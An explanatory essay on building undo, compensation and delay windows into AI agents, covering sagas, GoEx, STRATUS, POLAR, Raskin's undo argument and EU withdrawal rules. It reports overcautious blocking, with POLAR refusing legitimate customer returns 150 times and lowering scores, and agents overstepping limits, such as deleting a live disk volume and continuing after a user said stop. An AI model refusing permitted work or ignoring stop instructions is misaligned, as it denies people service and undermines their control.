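Databases group changes into transactions, in which either every change takes effect or none does. A long transaction can hold up everyone else who needs the same records. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed breaking a long transaction into a series of short ones, so that other users' work can run in between. If the series can't finish, the database runs compensating transactions to amend the part already done.

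Suppose Dana asks her agent to arrange a trip to a coffee trade fair:

| Step | Action | Compensation | Cost of compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserve a flight | Release the seat | Nothing |
| 2 | Book a hotel room | Cancel the booking | $40 |
| 3 | Buy a ticket to the fair | Not needed, because the fair has sold out | |

When step 3 fails, the agent works backwards, cancelling the hotel and then releasing the flight. Dana has no trip and no unwanted bookings, but she has lost $40. Other people may also have acted on the bookings while they existed. Luis might have seen the hotel in the shared calendar and booked a room there himself, and the agent's compensations wouldn't cancel his room.

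The agent could have avoided the fee by first checking whether the fair had tickets, since checking has no side effects. More generally, it should put the steps most likely to fail near the start and any irreversible step at the end. *Atomix* (2026) describes a similar trip with a refundable flight, a hotel that charges for cancellation and a confirmation email. The email can't be recalled once sent, so a system has to hold it until the rest of the booking is settled.

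A compensation can also fail. If the hotel's website is down, the agent has to record the unfinished cancellation and try again. A lost reply is harder to handle. In an example from *UndoBench* (2026), a payment company takes the money but its reply never arrives, so the agent sees only a timeout. If the agent pays again, Dana may pay twice. The agent should look up the payment first, or repeat the request with the same identifier so that the company can recognise the duplicate.

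The model should not have to work out afterwards how to compensate for each action. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises an earlier system for using prompts to choose the compensating action and fill in its details, because a model can get both wrong. When the agent books a hotel, the harness can store the cancellation command with the booking number.

### From GoEx to POLAR

GoEx, the open-source system that Patil and colleagues released in April 2024, was an early attempt to build undo into agents. They argued that people can often judge a result more easily than a plan, so GoEx let an agent act first and then let the user keep the result or undo it.

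For databases, GoEx could hold a transaction open until the user decided, which guaranteed a clean undo but could make others wait. It could also use a language model to write a command that reversed the original, then test both commands on a small copy of the database. When an action couldn't be undone, GoEx limited which accounts the agent could use. For example, a request to send a Slack message would give the agent access to Slack but not to the user's bank account. The paper shows that the design is possible but reports no measurements of how well it works.

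Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built *STRATUS*, a group of agents that repair cloud systems. Before each attempt, the repair agent records the state of the system and scores how bad the failure is, based on alerts, broken service promises and lost capacity. It then runs up to 20 commands. If the score is worse afterwards, or the system has crashed, an undo agent restores the recorded state. STRATUS blocks commands it can't reverse or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to backup storage instead of deleting it.

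Chen and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4o on 13 simulated failures:

| Version | Failures repaired | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |
| Several attempts, no undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| Several attempts, undo after each failed one | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds | $0.88 |

Retrying barely helped unless the agent first cleaned up after its last failure. Thirteen problems is a small sample, but a rise from three to nine is hard to dismiss. The results on a second benchmark are less convincing. STRATUS repaired half of the benchmark's 18 failures, but in eight of the problems it relied on the simulated faults disappearing when the affected part restarted, which real misconfigurations usually don't do.

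The safety guarantee also doesn't protect customers from a bad repair before it is undone. In one of the paper's examples, a bad repair raises the severity score from 15 to 30 before the undo brings it back to 15. The other agents never see the 30, but customers using the system at that moment would. The guarantee also assumes that the undo works perfectly and that no other program changes the system at the same time. The survey *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) found that companies use other repair agents in live systems, but that every report of results came from the operator that built the agent.

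Checking whether an action can be undone before taking it is an older idea than language-model agents. *Automatic Undo for Cloud Management via AI Planning* (Weber, Wada and colleagues, 2012) warned that a few wrong commands could delete a live disk volume, as happened at PocketOS 14 years later. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, October 2026) applies the idea to agents, using a handwritten list of which actions can reverse or compensate for which others. It works backwards through the agent's proposed steps, looks for a way to undo each one, and scores the step from 0 to 1. An exact undo scores close to 1, a compensation loses points for its cost, and an irreversible step scores 0. The whole sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR rejects any sequence below 0.80.

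If Dana's flight scored 0.99 and her hotel 0.855, the trip would score 0.855 and the agent could book it. If the agent added an email to the fair's organisers, the score would fall to 0 and POLAR would block the sequence.

Kang and colleagues tested this on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company, with six models. POLAR raised the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations. The pattern is clearest in four of the models:

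| Model | Airline, without POLAR | Airline, with POLAR | Shop, without POLAR | Shop, with POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.17 |

With POLAR, weak models did better on airline tasks, but the two strongest did worse, and most models did worse on retail tasks. With gpt-oss-120B, POLAR blocked returns of delivered goods 150 times. Returns can't be reversed, but that doesn't make them wrong, and customers often have good reason to ask for one.

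Even the gains may have little to do with finding recovery paths. In a separate test on airline tasks, Kang and colleagues removed almost every recovery path from the list, so POLAR refused nearly all changes. Qwen3 8B's score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. Perhaps the weak model made so many bad changes that blocking nearly all changes helped. The scores measure completed tasks, not harm, so the study can't show how much damage POLAR prevented. POLAR can ask the user for consent instead of refusing, which would suit the shop better, but the study has no reliable results for that option.

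### Undo instead of a warning

Designers argued for undo long before agents existed. In 2005, Platt asked in *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine* whether a confirmation dialog had ever saved anybody. Two years later, Aza Raskin made the best-known version of the argument in *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo*, an essay for the web design magazine A List Apart. He argued that people form habits, so they will sometimes click through a warning and realise their mistake a moment later. Designers can't prevent this, so they should let people undo the action. Raskin added that anyone deleting their own work always needs undo.

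Some of Anthropic's testers rejected the dangerous command they saw, so Platt overstated the case. But most approved it and would have needed a way to undo it, which supports Raskin's view.

The argument is weaker for agents because Raskin's user performs the action personally. Someone who closes the wrong document usually notices at once, but if an agent closes it overnight, nobody is there to notice. People often discover an agent's mistake weeks later, after a window like Railway's 48 hours has expired. A short window therefore works for visible disasters such as the one at PocketOS but does little for a missing row in a customer list.

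Raskin's rule also concerns the user's own work. An undo button on Dana's screen can't make a customer forget a price or restore Luis's edits to a file he has since closed. For these actions, the harness needs to delay the effect or ask before acting.

An expired undo window can also be mistaken for consent when the user never saw it. If an agent queues an email at 2:00 a.m. with a 30-second window, a sleeping user has no chance to cancel it. The agent should run the window only when the user is likely to be awake and reachable.

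### The EU's withdrawal button

European law gives consumers a much longer window for many online purchases, normally 14 days, in which they can withdraw without giving a reason. Since 19 June 2026, under Directive 2023/2673, sellers must also offer an online withdrawal function, with a label such as "withdraw from contract here", throughout that period. The consumer fills in a short statement and confirms it, and the seller sends an acknowledgement with the date and time. Most of the directive concerns financial services, but this rule covers other contracts that consumers make through a website or app, if they carry a right of withdrawal.

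If an agent buys a consumer the wrong kettle, the consumer can therefore send it back, though they may have to pay the postage. The law doesn't give this right for goods made to the buyer's specifications or hotel bookings for particular dates, so it wouldn't help with Dana's trip. It also protects only consumers, so Dana couldn't use it to return 2,000 boxes her agent had ordered for the firm.

An agent also needs authority to withdraw from a purchase. If it can use the withdrawal button, it could cancel an order its user wanted to keep, and the shop might have sold out by the time the user noticed.

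### A window for Dana's Friday email

Suppose Dana settles on 6% late on Thursday, writes "Send the letter to everyone tomorrow", and goes to bed. The pricing page goes live at nine on Friday. As before, the agent is 98% sure that it has understood her, and a mistaken letter would cost $400, so the expected loss is $8. The agent could tell Dana that it is about to send the letter, then wait a while in case she objects.

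A longer window gives Dana more time to see the notice, but customers may find the new price on the website before they hear from her. Suppose this risk costs $1 for each hour of delay. The chances below are invented. They assume a normal working morning and that Dana stops any wrong letter she is warned about.

| Window | Chance she reads the notice in time | Remaining expected loss | Cost of delay | Total |
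|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $8.00 | $0.00 | $8.00 |
| 30 seconds | 2% | $7.84 | $0.01 | $7.85 |
| 15 minutes | 40% | $4.80 | $0.25 | $5.05 |
| 1 hour | 70% | $2.40 | $1.00 | $3.40 |
| 2 hours | 80% | $1.60 | $2.00 | $3.60 |
| 4 hours | 90% | $0.80 | $4.00 | $4.80 |

An hour's delay is the cheapest of these. It is still the cheapest if she catches only half of the errors she is warned about, although the total cost rises to $6.20. If she catches only one in twenty, the delay costs more than it saves.

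The one-hour undo window must fall when Dana can use it, and starting it at midnight would give her almost no protection. The agent should wait until nine, check that the web page is live and shows the 6% increase, and then tell her: "The price letter goes to 1,200 customers at 10:00. It gives the same 6% increase as the website." If her calendar shows a flight until noon, the hour should start when she lands. If she can't be reached until the evening, the agent should ask her on Thursday night, while she can still answer, whether to send the letter before she can check it or leave customers to discover the price themselves over the weekend.

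The notice needs a cancel button that stops the mail service directly, because Summer Yue's agent kept working after she messaged it to stop. If Dana had never lifted Tuesday's hold, it would remain in place even if she said nothing at ten o'clock.

Some mistakes will get past Dana because she knows what the letter is supposed to say. At ten, the agent could send it to 50 customers and wait half an hour before sending the rest. If the greeting reads "Dear [first name]", one of them will probably write back. If the harm is proportional to the number of letters sent, a mistake caught at that stage would cost about $17 instead of $400.
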